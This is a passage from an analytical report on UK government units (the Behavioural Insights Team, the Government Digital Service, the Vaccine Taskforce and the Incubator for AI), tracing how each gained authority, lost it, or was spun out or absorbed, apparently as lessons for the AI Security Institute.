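The team could survive outside government because it had customers. It had started charging for its work more than a year before the spin-out, so its partners could see there was demand, and the Cabinet Office guaranteed it a large first client. A unit whose only possible customer is the government has much less to gain from becoming a company.

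Its method was also portable. A trial of reminder letters works much the same way in Manchester and Sydney, even if the results differ, and the staff could take their knowledge with them.

Finally, the team needed neither state secrets nor legal powers. HMRC sent the tax letters, held the payment records and could seize the property of people who did not pay. The team only designed the letters and helped to analyse the results, which a contractor can do. AISI, which tests unreleased AI models, might find it harder to work without state secrets or legal powers.

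Independence protected the team from the changes of leadership that had hurt the Delivery Unit. Cameron resigned in 2016, more than two years after the spin-out, and the company has stayed in business under every prime minister since. But the spin-out also ended the government's first claim on the team's time. From 2014, the Cabinet Office was one of a growing number of clients, and after 2021 it was no longer a shareholder.

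The government did keep much of the skill, partly because spreading it had been one of the team's original goals. The chief medical officer had lent staff to the team in its first year so that the health department could learn from it, and HMRC adopted the approach more widely after the letter experiments. Several departments were building their own behavioural teams before the spin-out. Halpern (2019) wrote in *Finding the 'unicorns'* that by 2019 such teams were flourishing across Whitehall and other public bodies. He had an interest in presenting his field as a success, though in-house teams were also potential competitors to his company. A departmental team has a narrower job than Halpern's had in 2010, when the cabinet secretary's board could move it from public health to unpaid taxes within a few months.

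## The Government Digital Service: early power, loss of control and repeated relocation

The coalition that set up the Behavioural Insights Team also created the Government Digital Service (GDS), in the Cabinet Office in 2011. Departments could ignore the team's advice, but GDS could refuse to let them spend money. Its staff built GOV.UK, which replaced hundreds of separate government websites. For about four years, GDS had more direct power over departments than Barber or Halpern ever did. It has changed departments twice since 2024, but it had lost much of its power well before the first move.

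### A letter asking for absolute authority

In 2010 Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, asked Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur and the government's digital champion, to review Directgov, the government's main website for the public. Her reply, a letter titled *Directgov 2010 and Beyond: Revolution Not Evolution* (Lane Fox, 2010), described millions of pages across hundreds of sites, costing about £560 million a year. The government had already announced closures that should cut this to about £200 million, and she thought it could eventually fall below £100 million.

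She expected much larger savings from getting people to deal with the government online. Moving 30% of contacts online would save more than £1.3 billion a year before costs, and moving half would save £2.2 billion. Many existing services were only partly online. Students applying for a loan, for example, still had to print and sign a 30-page document at the end.

Lane Fox wanted the Cabinet Office to appoint a digital chief executive with "absolute authority" over how people experienced every online service and the power to direct all online spending. Under her plan, departments would eventually stop running their own sites and write only what a central team commissioned. Six weeks later, Maude (2010) told her in *Francis Maude's reply to Martha Lane Fox's letter* that he was inclined to accept her proposals in full but had to consult his colleagues first. He had already asked officials to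 start recruiting someone to lead the work.

Mike Bracken, who had run digital development at the Guardian newspaper, took the job in 2011. Tom Loosemore, who had helped Lane Fox write the letter, became deputy director. He later told MPs in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) that senior officials had spent two decades handing technology to large outside suppliers, and that the government no longer had enough people who understood what it was buying. The founders wanted to bring those skills back and have small teams of designers, developers and policy officials improve services continuously. They had support from Labour, whose former Cabinet Office minister Tom Watson wrote that his own government should have done what Maude was about to do.

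Hiring was difficult at first. Dafydd Vaughan, a developer who joined in 2011, told the same MPs that before 2010, building public services would almost certainly have meant working for a big outsourcing company, which he did not want to do. Loosemore thought the recruitment process almost deliberately put off people like Vaughan. The team worked around this partly by blogging about its work, which attracted applicants who found the problems interesting.

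The Government Digital Service's own history gives some credit to the Directgov team, which was already closing hundreds of websites when the founders started. Sarah Richards, who later ran content design for GOV.UK, wrote that her team would never have got anything done if it had followed all the rules.

### GOV.UK, the service standard and spend controls

Bracken's team had three sources of power. The first was its ownership of GOV.UK, which opened in October 2012. Until then, people often had to know which department did what to find the right page. Lane Fox had noticed that only 12% of Directgov's visitors arrived through its home page, while 52% came from search engines, so each page had to make sense by itself. GOV.UK's editors wrote in plain language and studied how people used the pages. Its developers released new software about ten times a day, compared with once every six months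 under the old system.

Owning the site let the team overrule departments about what the public saw, but its control was never complete. Vaughan said that where departments' communications teams still published material, they tended to add duplicate pages and confuse people.

The second source of power was the service standard, a list of requirements that a new online service had to meet before it could go fully live. Assessors checked, for example, whether the department had tested the service with real users and could keep improving it after launch. A department could spend years on a service and then fail the assessment.

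Spend controls were the third, and Loosemore considered them the most important. GDS operated them on behalf of the Treasury. A department that wanted to spend more than £100,000 on a digital project needed approval from Bracken's team, which could ask why the contract was so long or why a smaller supplier could not do the work.

Loosemore said that when the Home Office was keen to change in 2013 and 2014, the team trusted it to get on with the work and checked in every three months. The team watched departments much more closely if they were attached to billion-pound contracts with their existing suppliers. Maude helped by calling in the heads of global technology companies and telling them that the old arrangements were over.

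### What the savings and new services amounted to

The controls reduced spending on IT by £1.3 billion in the five years to April 2016, according to figures GDS gave for the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017). A ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business, lists savings of £365 million in 2012/13, £91 million in 2013/14, £391 million in 2014/15 and £339 million in 2015/16. These make up about £1.19 billion of the total, although the 2012/13 figure includes some savings from redesigning services.

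Government auditors had checked the yearly figures, but such savings are hard to measure. Officials must estimate what a department would have spent without the controls, and a department that expects a cut may ask for more than it needs. Computer Weekly's *NAO criticises GDS IT savings method* reports that the National Audit Office objected to how the service calculated some of its 2013/14 savings. Still, the reported savings for 2015/16 were more than twice the service's budget for the following year, so the controls would probably have been worthwhile even if the true savings were much smaller.

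The auditors also found that the controls covered too many small projects. In 2015/16, requests for up to £1 million took up 47% of the staff time spent on the controls but produced 1% of the savings. On average, an hour spent on larger requests therefore saved nearly 90 times as much as an hour on smaller ones.

The new services had mixed results. In 2012 GDS and the largest departments picked 25 services, called exemplars, to redesign from end to end. By March 2015, 15 were live and another five were open to the public as trials, which was quick by government standards. But when GDS reviewed the 22 exemplars for which it had data, only 12 had a positive net present value, meaning their expected benefits over time exceeded their costs.

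In nearly two-thirds of the exemplars, the department had improved the online service without making the systems behind it more efficient. A better web form helps the person filling it in, but the department saves little if its staff still have to process the form on a 30-year-old computer system. The billions of pounds in savings that Lane Fox had estimated depended on changing those systems as well as the online services.

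Bracken's team also hoped to move work from large suppliers to small ones. It helped set up G-Cloud, a catalogue of online services for public bodies, and 64% of sales through it went to small and medium-sized companies. Yet large companies still received 94% of the government's spending with suppliers in 2015/16, only one percentage point less than three years earlier.

### Conflict with departments

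Departments had reasons to resist GDS. It could block a project, but the permanent secretary remained responsible for the consequences. GDS worsened relations in 2012 by demanding that every permanent secretary put a digital leader on the department's board. Loosemore admitted that this was very unpopular, but said they all did it eventually.

They also argued about what "digital by default", the government's slogan for its online services, meant. Loosemore's team wanted online services that were good enough for most people to choose, so that staff would have more time for those who needed help by phone or in person. Some departments took the slogan as permission to save money by hiding their phone numbers.

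The worst conflict was over Universal Credit, a new benefit meant to replace several older ones. In 2013 Loosemore joined the review that stopped the project, which had produced very little after three years and roughly £450 million. He and his colleagues then helped the Department for Work and Pensions start again with policy, technology and operations staff in one place instead of three cities. He was proud of the result, and many of his staff moved to the department to continue the work. But relations between ministers became difficult, and Loosemore said the project was "toxic" enough to put him and others in hospital.

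By 2018 Loosemore was a partner at Public Digital, a consultancy that helps foreign governments set up digital services like his old one, so he had a commercial as well as a personal interest in arguing for a strong central team. The National Audit Office, which had no such interest, gave a more mixed account. It agreed that the service had changed how the government approached technology, but found that departments struggled to understand what the controls required and to predict the judgement of the people whose approval they needed. The standards were broad principles that left room for disagreement, some guidance overlapped, and some had disappeared from the web.

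### More money and less authority

Maude left the Cabinet Office in 2015, after five years as the minister responsible. Bracken resigned a few months later. Loosemore, design director Ben Terrett and the director of strategy soon followed, according to ITPro's *GDS is still Government's "digital core", insists Hancock*. There were rumours that John Manzoni, the chief executive of the civil service, did not support Bracken's plan for "government as a platform", in which all departments would share systems for common tasks such as taking payments. Matt Hancock, the new minister, insisted that the plan would continue.

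Loosemore explained the departures more calmly, saying the founders had always known that a disruptive team was right for the beginning but not for the next stage, and that they had waited until after the election to leave. Their successor, Stephen Foreshew-Cain, wanted GDS to back officials in departments who were trying to work in the new way. The plan was sensible, but he lasted only about a year.

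Kevin Cunnington replaced him in 2016, and the Cabinet Office said this "categorically" did not mean it would break up the service. Computer Weekly's sceptical article *How to break up GDS without breaking up GDS* drew on insiders to list ways Whitehall could do so without admitting it.

The Treasury funded GDS generously in this period, giving it £455 million for the four years to March 2020. Its budget for 2016/17 was £150 million. The service planned to spend 57% of its budget on shared systems. But in July 2016 its advisory board said it needed a high-level vision, and the National Audit Office found a widespread view across government that it had struggled to adapt as it grew. Like the later Delivery Unit, GDS had more work to do with less support from the top of government.

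The Institute for Government called for a stronger minister (Flood, 2017, *Institute for Government fears a future British digital public sector is in doubt*). Two years later, a committee of MPs concluded that GDS had "lost its way". According to the Global Government Forum's *UK’s digital strategy has lost momentum, say MPs*, the committee blamed the loss of senior staff and weak political leadership since Maude's departure. Between 2016 and 2018, the UK also fell from first to fourth in the United Nations' ranking of online government. This modest fall could mean that other countries had improved faster.

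The spend controls still existed, but accounts of them differ. An official told Loosemore that the people who ran them had become harmless: "They just turn up. We treat them just like birdwatchers." The Department for Work and Pensions was more positive. In April 2017 it began piloting a process in which it showed GDS its whole list of planned projects instead of seeking approval for each one, and in a post on the GDS blog the department's staff called this a real partnership. The new process dealt with the auditors' complaint about small requests, and a department that had fought with GDS over Universal Credit was bound to prefer it. It is hard to tell from these accounts whether GDS could still refuse a project.

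Loosemore had no doubt that GDS had become weaker. He told the Science and Technology Committee that Manzoni wanted departments to keep their sovereignty, and that permanent secretaries had stopped the appointment of a central chief data officer. He said there was "no stick at all" behind the standards, and he wanted to bring back the spend controls immediately.

### Verify

The clearest example of the service's limits is Verify, which was meant to let people prove their identity online once and then use any government service. The user chose a private company, which checked documents and other records and confirmed the user's identity to the department. The government paid the company for its checks.

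If only a few departments adopt a system like this, people have little reason to sign up, and the remaining departments then have little reason to join. GDS therefore needed the largest departments to adopt Verify early. But many of them found it harder to adopt than they had expected, and some people found it difficult to use.

By 2017 only 12 services used Verify, and GDS had retreated from making it compulsory. Nine of the 12 also let people log in another way. The National Audit Office pointed out that this undermined the business case, which relied on departments not running duplicate systems. Verify had taken up 21% of GDS's spending in 2015/16, according to Computer Weekly's *Can GDS avoid becoming just another Whitehall silo?*. Some of the money for the identity companies went unspent because so few people had signed up.

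The government later closed Verify, and GDS now runs a different login system, One Login. Verify's design was probably part of the problem, since people found it hard to use. But GDS also could not make a large department abandon its own system, even though it had plenty of money and technical skill. GOV.UK, by contrast, had succeeded partly because departments had to join it.

### A split, a merger and a new department

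The service began losing parts of its work in 2018. Theresa May, then prime minister, moved data policy to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) that April, and Bracken complained on Twitter that this was the end of a central authority for digital and data, according to ITPro's *Prime minister strips government data function from GDS*. Digital identity policy also moved to DCMS a few months later. Because Hancock was by then running DCMS, people wondered whether the whole service would follow, according to Civil Service World's *'On reflection I feel more optimistic'*.

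The think tank Policy Exchange argued that DCMS should take over the Government Digital Service, because splitting digital work between two departments made it slower and left nobody clearly accountable, according to ITPro's *Give DCMS responsibility for GDS, urges think tank*. Loosemore preferred to keep the service in the Cabinet Office, which he called "the least bad" home for it. He doubted that the tax authority would worry much about a message from DCMS.

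In 2021 the Cabinet Office set up a separate Central Digital and Data Office, so two central bodies shared the work Bracken had once run.

Keir Starmer's government brought the central digital teams back together, but in a different department. Days after the 2024 election, it announced that GDS, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI would move to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) (Horton, 2024, *Government relaunches DSIT as digital centre of government*). In January 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told MPs that the combined team was in place under the GDS name. It had also absorbed the Geospatial Commission, which worked on location data, and part of a unit working on responsible uses of technology (Kyle, 2025). That June it took on cyber security for the whole public sector, according to Cyber Exchange's *DSIT Assumes Responsibility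 for Government and Public Sector Cyber Security* (2025).

DSIT gave up trying to recruit a chief digital officer to lead the enlarged service and relied on a series of interim heads until its permanent secretary, Emran Mian, took on the role himself. At one point, five of the eight managers with digital jobs were interim, according to Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade*.

MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reviewed progress in June 2026. The public sector was spending over £26 billion a year on digital technology and employed nearly 100,000 digital and data specialists. But the committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) concluded that the government had a vision for digital services but no clear plan to achieve it. The committee thought ministers had damaged their credibility with claims such as £45 billion a year in savings, and it listed Verify among past projects that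 had overspent or disappointed.

The committee also thought the 2024 move had been a mistake. It said the resulting delays had "hamstrung delivery" and that the Cabinet Office should have housed the service. But it considered a reversal unrealistic so far into the parliament, and instead asked for changes including a cabinet-level minister for digital reform, an urgent review of what GDS was for, and a chief digital officer with the rank of permanent secretary, according to Local Government Lawyer, a legal news site.

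### The break-up of July 2026

Seven weeks later, Andy Burnham abolished DSIT. Rishi Sunak had created the department in 2023, and Burnham divided its work among three others.

| New home | Main responsibilities taken from DSIT |
|---|---|
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | GDS, telecoms, cyber security, digital skills and online safety |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Science and innovation policy, research funding and the Sovereign AI Fund |
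| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI |

DCMS had lost the word "digital" from its name when Sunak created DSIT, and now got it back. It also took over digital identity policy from the Cabinet Office, though this was a smaller brief than before because Burnham had just scrapped Starmer's plan for a national digital ID.

The main argument for the break-up was that technology now affects every area of policy and should not sit in a department of its own. A minister told the House of Lords that science and AI were having a growing effect across government and the economy, and described the restructuring as a promotion for AI. In a fact sheet, the UK government separately justified enlarging DCMS on the grounds that the boundaries between print, broadcasting and social media have dissolved. This is a reasonable argument for putting media, telecoms and online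 safety together, but its relevance to GDS is less clear, because GDS staff mostly build systems for things like logging in to government services.

City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the idea came from inside the Cabinet Office and that Burnham's team then approved it. No 10 and DSIT refused to comment.

Most of the published reaction was hostile, and much of it was about disruption. Dunlop wrote in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, for the Institute for Government, that DSIT had finally recovered from the trouble of being set up and would now have to start again. Laura Gilbert, former head of the Incubator for AI, said staff affected by the previous reorganisation had received their new laptops only that week. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) reported that a consultant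 who works with the government did not expect to get anything done before September or October.

Critics also worried that GDS would lose authority. In Computer Weekly's *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled*, a member of the House of Lords argued that GDS had built its influence by being close enough to the centre of government to impose standards on departments that would otherwise have ignored them. From DCMS it could only try to persuade them. Ball called DCMS "traditionally a minnow of a department". Most of the public bodies it oversees are museums, arts organisations and sports bodies, which give it little leverage over the tax authority or the Home Office.

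Chi Onwurah, who chaired the committee that had reported in June, warned that the three departments might be too busy to give their new subjects enough attention (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). Her committee had wanted GDS to return to the Cabinet Office but had thought another move was unrealistic. GDS was moved anyway, to a department even further from the centre.

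Not everyone regretted the end of DSIT. Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, listed its low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress, and thought it had been too impressed by American technology companies. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, expected grand plans for digital reform to recede for a while and thought this might not be a bad thing. Hillman (2026) argued in *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster* that the people in charge matter more than the departmental arrangements. GDS's history partly supports him, since its authority faded while it was still in the Cabinet Office, after Maude and Bracken left. Even Dunlop, who opposed the break-up, acknowledged that GDS had struggled there too.

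By September GDS was part of the DCMS hierarchy but had no single head. DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026) divides it between two of the department's five directors general. Christine Bellamy runs the products, including GOV.UK and One Login, and Emily Middleton runs strategy, assurance and work with other departments. The central digital work is therefore split in two again, although both parts now share a name and a department.

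Responsibility for AI is still confusing. Burnham gave the Cabinet Office the lead on AI adoption across the civil service. But Middleton's official profile, *Emily Middleton* (2024, updated October 2026), lists public sector AI adoption among her duties, and the government's chief AI officer works in her group.

### Decline, or success by becoming ordinary

The Government Digital Service's loss of power can be read as a sign of success as well as of decline. Its founders wanted to start a movement across government, and if that movement succeeded, it would no longer need a powerful central team. Loosemore told the Science and Technology Committee that by 2018 departments should not need chief digital officers, because the new way of working should be normal.

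There is good evidence that GDS's methods spread. The National Audit Office found that departments widely used agile development, in which a team builds a service in small steps and tests each one, instead of specifying everything at the start. Many people who had learned these methods at GDS went on to work in departments. Loosemore also said governments around the world were setting up their own versions of GDS, though his business was helping them do so.

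The methods have been less successful where several departments must agree. Someone starting a business must deal with both the company register and the tax authority, and in 2018 departments were still arguing over which number should identify a business. Many departments refused to use GDS's shared payment system, although it could have replaced hundreds of separate ones. A skilled digital team in each department does not solve these problems, because each team works for a permanent secretary who has little reason to give up a system for the benefit of other departments.

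Harder work may explain part of the apparent decline. Bracken's staff could build a website largely by themselves, but replacing an old benefits system takes years of help from the department that runs it. GDS might have slowed down even with all its original powers. Still, the spend controls were designed for this kind of problem, and by 2018 Loosemore was hearing that departments no longer took them seriously. GDS was then still in the Cabinet Office, with a budget far larger than most startup units get, and did not move to another department until six years later.

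## The Vaccine Taskforce: success in an emergency, then absorption

The Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Covid-19 vaccines for the UK, existed only from April 2020 to September 2022, but ministers chose it as their model when they turned to AI. In March 2023 they announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI. The UK government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published the following month, describes the new body as "modelled on the success of the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce". When ministers named Ian Hogarth as its chair, they promised "the same agility and delegated authority" (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).

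The Vaccine Taskforce had obvious appeal as a model. In 2020 ministers had to act fast in a technical field that few officials understood, and in 2023 they described AI in similar terms. The taskforce had also produced a result that almost everyone in the country knew about.

### An outside chair with a six-month term

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wanted a team to work on vaccines separately from the health department. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (the business department) set one up in April 2020. At first it consisted of a few civil servants who knew little about the pharmaceutical industry, according to *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (Bingham, 2025). Her statement to the public inquiry into the pandemic draws largely on *The Long Shot*, her 2022 book about the taskforce.

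Kate Bingham was a venture capitalist who had spent about 30 years building biotech companies. On 5 May 2020 Matt Hancock, the health secretary, asked her on Boris Johnson's behalf to take the unpaid job of chairing the taskforce. She agreed on several conditions, including a direct reporting line to the prime minister, a dedicated budget, quick decisions and a term of only six months. The government largely accepted them in her appointment letter.

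Johnson gave Bingham three goals: secure vaccines for the UK, see that vaccines reached the rest of the world fairly, and prepare the country for future pandemics. He also hoped the first successful vaccine would have "a British flag on it". Bingham told him she would look for a safe and effective vaccine wherever it came from.

Bingham saw little of Johnson after that, though she says his support was strong and consistent. Michael Barber's unit had lost influence when Blair stopped finding time for stocktakes. Bingham probably needed less of the prime minister's time because nobody in government doubted that vaccines were the priority.

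Nick Elliott, who had a military background and had worked in defence procurement, became director general and ran the Whitehall side. Bingham recruited the industry specialists. Her deputy, Clive Dix, who had run two biotech companies she had backed, assembled the team that assessed the vaccines. By December 2020 the taskforce had the equivalent of about 202 full-time staff, of whom 80 came from outside the civil service, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020).

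Before Bingham arrived, officials had asked a management consultancy with no specialist knowledge of vaccines to survey the field and recommend which vaccines to buy. She gave the job to Dix's team instead. GDS's founders had also wanted government to have experts inside it rather than rely on outside firms.

### Why the taskforce bought seven vaccines

About 190 Covid-19 vaccines were in development around the world in April 2020. The taskforce first ruled out any that could not start clinical trials that year, which left around 50. It cut these to 23 based on the likely immune response and whether each company could deliver what it promised, and began detailed checks on 12. Dix's specialists wanted to know whether a vaccine was likely to be safe, whether it would work in the people most at risk, and whether the company could make it quickly in large quantities.

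The Taskforce ended up with seven vaccines of four types. Two were mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making part of the coronavirus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Two were viral vector vaccines, which use a harmless virus to carry the instructions. Two contained a protein from the coronavirus, and one contained the whole coronavirus, inactivated. The first two types were quick to develop, but when Bingham started, no regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine, or a viral vector vaccine of this kind, for any disease. The two older types were slower to develop but better understood.

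Buying several vaccines made it more likely that at least one would work. The taskforce estimated that any one vaccine had a 5% to 10% chance of proving safe and effective, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. If each has a 10% chance and the results are independent, the chance that all seven fail is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 52%. If each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 30%.

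Each additional vaccine helps less than the one before, but if each has a 10% chance of working, the seventh still adds about 5 percentage points to the chance that at least one works. The business department estimated the programme's economic benefits at between £11 billion and £231 billion. At the lower figure, those 5 points were worth nearly £600 million, about twice the £294 million that the department originally expected to spend on an average vaccine. These figures are very rough, and Bingham called the department's calculations speculation.

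The seven deals turned out to cost more, at £3.7 billion or about £530 million each, but the government risked only part of that. Under the first five contracts, worth £2.9 billion, it agreed to pay £914 million before any vaccine had approval. If the vaccine failed, it could recover all of the upfront payment under one contract and some of it under two others.

The regulator eventually approved all seven vaccines. If each had had an independent 10% chance, the odds of all seven succeeding would have been one in ten million, so something was wrong with the assumptions. The 10% estimate was probably too low, and the results were also linked, because most of the vaccines targeted the same part of the virus, the spike protein. It turned out to be a good target. If it had been a bad one, most of the vaccines could have failed together, which is why the taskforce also wanted a whole-virus vaccine.

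The table combines the National Audit Office's figures for orders in December 2020 with later dates from Bingham and the government's review.

| Vaccine | Type | Doses (millions) | UK approval | What happened to the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | 40 | 2 December 2020 | Used from 8 December 2020, with large further orders |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 100 | 30 December 2020 | About half used in the UK and half donated |
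| Moderna | mRNA | 7 | 8 January 2021 | Used from April 2021, with further orders |
| Janssen | Viral vector | 30 | 28 May 2021 | Cut to 20 million, all donated |
| Novavax | Protein | 60 | 3 February 2022 | Cut to between 1 and 16 million |
| Valneva | Whole virus | 60 | 14 April 2022 | Cancelled in September 2021 |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | 60 | 21 December 2022 | Cut to 7.5 million |

The total was 357 million doses, more than five for every person in the country. Nobody could have reliably predicted which vaccines would succeed, though the total looks excessive now. Bingham had regarded the vaccine from Sanofi and GSK, the world's two largest vaccine companies, as a dependable reserve, but it was the last of the seven to win approval. AstraZeneca had hoped to supply 30 million doses by September 2020, but its early production estimates were far too optimistic.

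### Faster approval, with ministers still in charge

Bingham wanted decisions to be as quick as in venture capital, but the taskforce still had to follow the ordinary spending rules. Every large purchase needed a full business case, often over 100 pages long, and an assessment by the department's accounting officer. Bingham was surprised that the standard template had sections on strategy, economics and management but none on science.

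The government kept the same approval steps but sped them up. The Treasury raised the business department's limit for a single investment from £70 million to £150 million, and the Cabinet Office raised its limit for commercial purchases from £10 million to £50 million. The department cut the time it took to decide on the taskforce's larger investment proposals from four weeks to between seven and nine days. Anything above £150 million then went to a panel of four ministers, from the business department, the health department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. They met at short notice and could settle in one meeting what their departments might have argued about for weeks. By 8 December 2020 the panel had met six times and approved every vaccine contract.

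The business department had therefore held most of the "delegated authority" that ministers later promised the AI taskforce. Bingham could recommend a purchase but not make one. In the summer of 2020 the taskforce provisionally agreed to buy AstraZeneca's long-acting antibodies for about 500,000 people whose immune systems might not respond to a vaccine. The health department then decided it did not want them, and the government never signed a contract. Bingham still thinks this was a serious mistake. Antibodies cost about £1,000 a dose, compared with about £10 for a typical vaccine.

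The preparation helped the UK meet a 24-hour deadline in July 2020. By Bingham's account, Pfizer and BioNTech warned that the US government planned to requisition all of their vaccine, and that the UK had a day to agree binding terms protecting the companies from legal claims. Officials had spent weeks estimating the possible cost of such claims, and Bingham had warned ministers that they might have to decide quickly.

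### How much of the success belonged to the taskforce

On 8 December 2020, six days after the regulator approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the UK became the first Western country to start vaccinating its population against Covid-19. The health services gave about 132 million vaccinations in 2021, according to *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, which Hallett published in April 2026 with her public inquiry's report on vaccines. She cites an estimate that by March 2023 the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and over 25,000 in Scotland.

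The taskforce deserves only part of the credit. Hallett also credits decades of research, strong British science and a regulator that reviewed trial data as they arrived. The NHS organised most of the injections. Before Bingham became chair, Oxford University and AstraZeneca had already worked out their partnership, including a commitment to supply the UK, so the country would very probably have had their vaccine anyway.

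The Pfizer-BioNTech deal is better evidence of what the taskforce added. The UK agreed terms on 20 July 2020, two days before the United States and almost four months before the European Union. When Bingham took over, officials expected to back vaccines from AstraZeneca, Imperial College London and Moderna. Her specialists rejected Imperial's because they doubted it could be made in bulk, and ordered only a little of Moderna's because they did not expect much of it before mid-2021.

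### The criticisms and the replies

Bingham faced accusations of cronyism. Johnson had chosen her without an open competition, she had known him since university, and her husband was a Treasury minister. Her firm had also done business with several of the companies she was negotiating with, including Pfizer, which had invested in one of the firm's funds.

She replies that officials examined her interests thoroughly before she started. She gave up two outside roles, and her firm agreed not to invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies while she was chair. An investment trust the firm managed stopped trading vaccine shares until a year after she left. Ministers made the final decisions. These safeguards were substantial but could not remove the problem entirely, because the government had hired her partly for her contacts. She first approached BioNTech, for example, through an executive whose previous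 company she had backed.

A second complaint was that the taskforce paid outside communications advisers when the business department, Bingham was told, had 120 communications staff of its own. The taskforce hired Admiral Associates to help launch a register of people willing to join vaccine trials. Bingham says that the department's press office lacked the skills for this, that a former head of the NHS's clinical research network recommended the firm, and that civil servants handled the contract. Her reply explains why the taskforce wanted specialist help, but doesn't show whether it paid a fair price. More than 500,000 people had joined the register by the middle of 2021, and nearly 50,000 took part in trials.

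The National Audit Office had more technical concerns, including that the taskforce had not scored the vaccines on a common scale, which made its choices harder to compare afterwards. Officials answered that ministers had to decide on each vaccine as information arrived. Public Health England, which would have to store and distribute the vaccines, had also complained that the taskforce's senior boards did not always include people with experience of running vaccination programmes. The agency did not get regular senior representation until September 2020.

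Bingham was furious about the audit itself, which began in August 2020, before the taskforce had signed most of its contracts. She wrote to the head of the National Audit Office that the audit had obstructed her team at a crucial time. Her irritation is understandable, but the government was committing billions of pounds at unusual speed, and Parliament had good reason to want an outside check before the money was spent.

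The longest-running dispute is about the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in Oxfordshire. The government had agreed to fund the centre before the pandemic, but it was not yet built when the pandemic began. The government announced another £93 million in May 2020 and £48 million in March 2021 to enlarge the centre and open it sooner. In April 2022, with the building still unfinished, the centre's board decided to sell it to the American company Catalent. Bingham says that the UK lost a valuable asset without securing a right to use it in the next pandemic, and that Catalent paused work that November. The government replies that a factory in Oxford and suppliers abroad had met the country's needs, and that Catalent had planned to invest about £120 million in the site. The factory and foreign suppliers made the centre unnecessary for Covid-19, but its supporters also wanted it for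 later pandemics.

### Absorption in three steps

Bingham left in December 2020, a month later than planned. Before she left, the taskforce recommended a permanent successor in a paper, a National Vaccines Agency within the business department. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) has since released the paper. Bingham says the department refused to publish it at the time because readers might have mistaken it for government policy.

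Dix succeeded her as chair but soon resigned. According to Bingham, he never received a letter of appointment and did not have the authority or cooperation she had. Richard Sykes, a former head of GSK who had reviewed the taskforce's work in 2020, then chaired it until 2022.

In August 2021 the taskforce became a joint unit of the business and health departments, and the health department took responsibility for vaccine supply. In October 2022 the taskforce ceased to exist as a separate unit, and the government divided its remaining work. The UK Health Security Agency, which deals with infectious diseases and other threats to health, took over buying vaccines as a "permanent function". The Office for Life Sciences, a joint unit of two departments, took over the work on British manufacturing.

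### Whether the government lost the capability

Bingham argues that the government kept the Taskforce's functions but lost what had made them work. She says that civil servants removed the industry experts and that Whitehall went back to treating companies as adversaries. Her main example is Valneva, which was making its vaccine in Scotland. The government cancelled the contract in September 2021, shortly before trial results showed that the vaccine worked, and more than 100 jobs were lost. She also objects that the government came to rely almost entirely on mRNA vaccines after she had bought four types of vaccine, and that it never built the antibody factory her team had proposed.

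The government gives a more favourable account. It says that the taskforce put over £405 million into vaccine manufacturing, and that ministers later agreed a long-term partnership with Moderna, which will make vaccines in the UK. It cut orders because the country had more successful vaccines than it needed. It also had a scientific reason to prefer mRNA vaccines, because the independent committee that advises on vaccination recommended them as boosters, partly on the basis of a trial comparing seven vaccines that the taskforce had funded.

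That trial is good evidence against Bingham's claim that officials bought more mRNA doses out of ignorance. On the wider question, neither side is neutral. Bingham is defending her own record and invests in the industry that she says the government mistreated. The government reviewed its own performance and left the long-term part of the third goal, preparing for future pandemics, to a separate evaluation, though this is the goal on which Bingham thinks it failed most badly. Buying more of a proven vaccine takes much less expertise than choosing among 190 unproven ones, so routine purchases since 2022 are weak evidence of how the Health Security Agency would cope with a new virus.

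Some of the loss was built into the design. DSIT called the taskforce "a temporary unit" in its opening statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), and Bingham had insisted on a six-month term. Most specialists who interrupt their careers for an emergency will return to them afterwards. The government could have kept more of them as advisers, but it would have had to give them a good reason to stay.

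Hallett praised the taskforce and warned the government not to let the country's capability "wither", which suggests she thought some of it had survived. She recommended a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparations for developing, buying and making vaccines and treatments. Bingham wants a permanent pandemic security chief from the private sector, with a budget and a direct line to the prime minister. In her view, a competent government would always maintain this expertise and would not need taskforces.

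## The Incubator for AI: absorbed into a larger service within two years

The Incubator for AI (i.AI) is a team of engineers and other specialists who build AI tools for the British public sector. It resembles AISI more closely than any earlier unit does. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, launched it in November 2023, the month Parliament received AISI's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Both units recruited technical staff from outside the civil service and compared themselves to startups. But AISI tests other people's models, while i.AI uses models to help with work such as taking minutes. After only 14 months as a separate unit, i.AI became part of GDS.

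### Promises, staff and pay

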